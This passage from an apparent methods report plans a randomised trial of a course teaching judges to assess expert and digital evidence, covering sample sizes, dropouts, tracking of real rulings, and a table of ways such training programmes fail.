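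These numbers are enough to detect a fall in the unsound evidence that judges admit. A course that made judges suspicious of everything would also produce that fall, so the main result should be discrimination. Measuring that gap takes more judges, because chance affects the admission rates for both sound and unsound exhibits. Suppose both groups admit 80% of the sound exhibits, and a judge's rulings on sound exhibits are unrelated to the same judge's rulings on unsound ones. The variance of one judge's gap, V, is then 0.4 × (0.244 + 0.16), or about 0.16. The 0.4 is the 1.6 ÷ 4 from above, 0.244 is the average of 0.24 and 0.2475, and 0.16 is 0.8 × 0.2. The number needed is:

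judges per group = (1.96 + 0.84)² × 2V ÷ 0.15² ≈ 113

If judges who are strict with unsound evidence are equally strict with sound evidence, subtracting one rate from the other cancels out that strictness. The study then needs fewer judges, but researchers would be unwise to count on this.

The academy also has to allow for dropouts. In the Pakistani economics trial, about a quarter of the judges did not complete the second test. At that rate, an academy that wants to finish with 113 judges per group would have to start with about 151 in each, or 302 in total. A small state could reach that number only by joining with others. If judges in the same courthouse are likely to share what they learn, the lottery should choose whole courthouses, which further increases the number of judges needed.

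Even this trial, with 113 judges per group, could miss a useful course. If a course for judges has the same effect as the average educational meeting for health professionals, the share of unsound evidence admitted might fall from 60% to 53%. Detecting that fall would take about 313 judges per group with four unsound exhibits each, before allowing for dropouts. The smaller trial will estimate the change in discrimination to within about 10 points. An estimate of 5 points would therefore be compatible with a harmful course or a very good one, and the academy should not report it as proof that training does not work.

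### From the test to real rulings

Starting on the day of the lottery, the academy should record the judges' rulings in real cases. For each challenge to an expert or a digital exhibit, including those decided without a written opinion, it needs to note who raised the problem, which side offered the evidence, whether the judge admitted, limited or excluded it, and what reasons the judge gave.

Independent specialists can check whether the rulings were right by reading each expert's report, without seeing the judge's name or decision, and rating it as sound or unsound. They will disagree more often than they did about the test exhibits, and that disagreement is worth reporting.

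Real cases will provide much less data than the test. If each of 113 judges per group rules on one unsound exhibit before the waiting group takes the course, researchers will probably be able to detect only a fall of about 18 points or more. A longer wait would provide more rulings but would frustrate the waiting judges. Once those judges have taken the course, there is no longer an untrained group chosen by lottery, and researchers must rely on weaker comparisons.

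The academy should treat the real rulings mainly as a check on the test. If trained judges do better on the exhibits but rule no differently in court, their written reasons may explain why. Perhaps precedent bound them, or the lawyers never challenged the evidence.

### How programmes go wrong

The trial can reveal five common failures, provided that the researchers build the signs into it from the start.

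| What goes wrong | Sign in the results | What to try next |
|---|---|---|
| Confidence rises without skill | Trained judges feel surer, but discrimination stays the same | Replace lectures with practice, and tell judges which rulings they got wrong |
| Judges exclude everything | They admit less sound evidence as well as less unsound evidence | Add sound examples and explain why they are sound |
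| One side gains | Judges treat the same exhibit differently when the other side offers it | Replace one-sided examples and review the teachers and funders |
| Skills fade | Trained judges' advantage shrinks between the first test and the six-month test | Add a refresher or a card for the bench |
| Judges learn last year's fakes | They catch fakes made with the tools in the course but miss newer ones | Teach them to check a file's origin and history |

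Satisfaction surveys would not detect any of these failures, and their scores would even rise if judges became more confident. A good course may lower judges' confidence at first, so it is more useful to test whether they are less confident in the rulings they got wrong than in those they got right, as judges who know their limits should be.

Researchers can check whether training favours one side by presenting the same exhibit to half of the judges as prosecution evidence and to the other half as defence evidence. Real rulings are harder to interpret, because if trained judges exclude more prosecution experts, they may have become biased, or the prosecution may have been offering more of the unsound evidence.

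The last two failures look alike if the six-month test contains only new fakes, because judges who miss them may have forgotten the lesson or may have learned one that no longer works. Set C should therefore include fakes from the tools the course used and from tools released since, because judges who have forgotten the lesson will miss both kinds and the others will miss only the newer ones.

Before the first lottery, the academy should write down what it will do in response to each possible result. For example, it might decide to offer the course to every judge only if discrimination is at least 10 points higher after six months and judges admit nearly as much sound evidence as before. Without such a rule, the academy could easily find a reason to continue, because by the time the results arrive it will have paid the teachers and the judges will probably have said they enjoyed the course.
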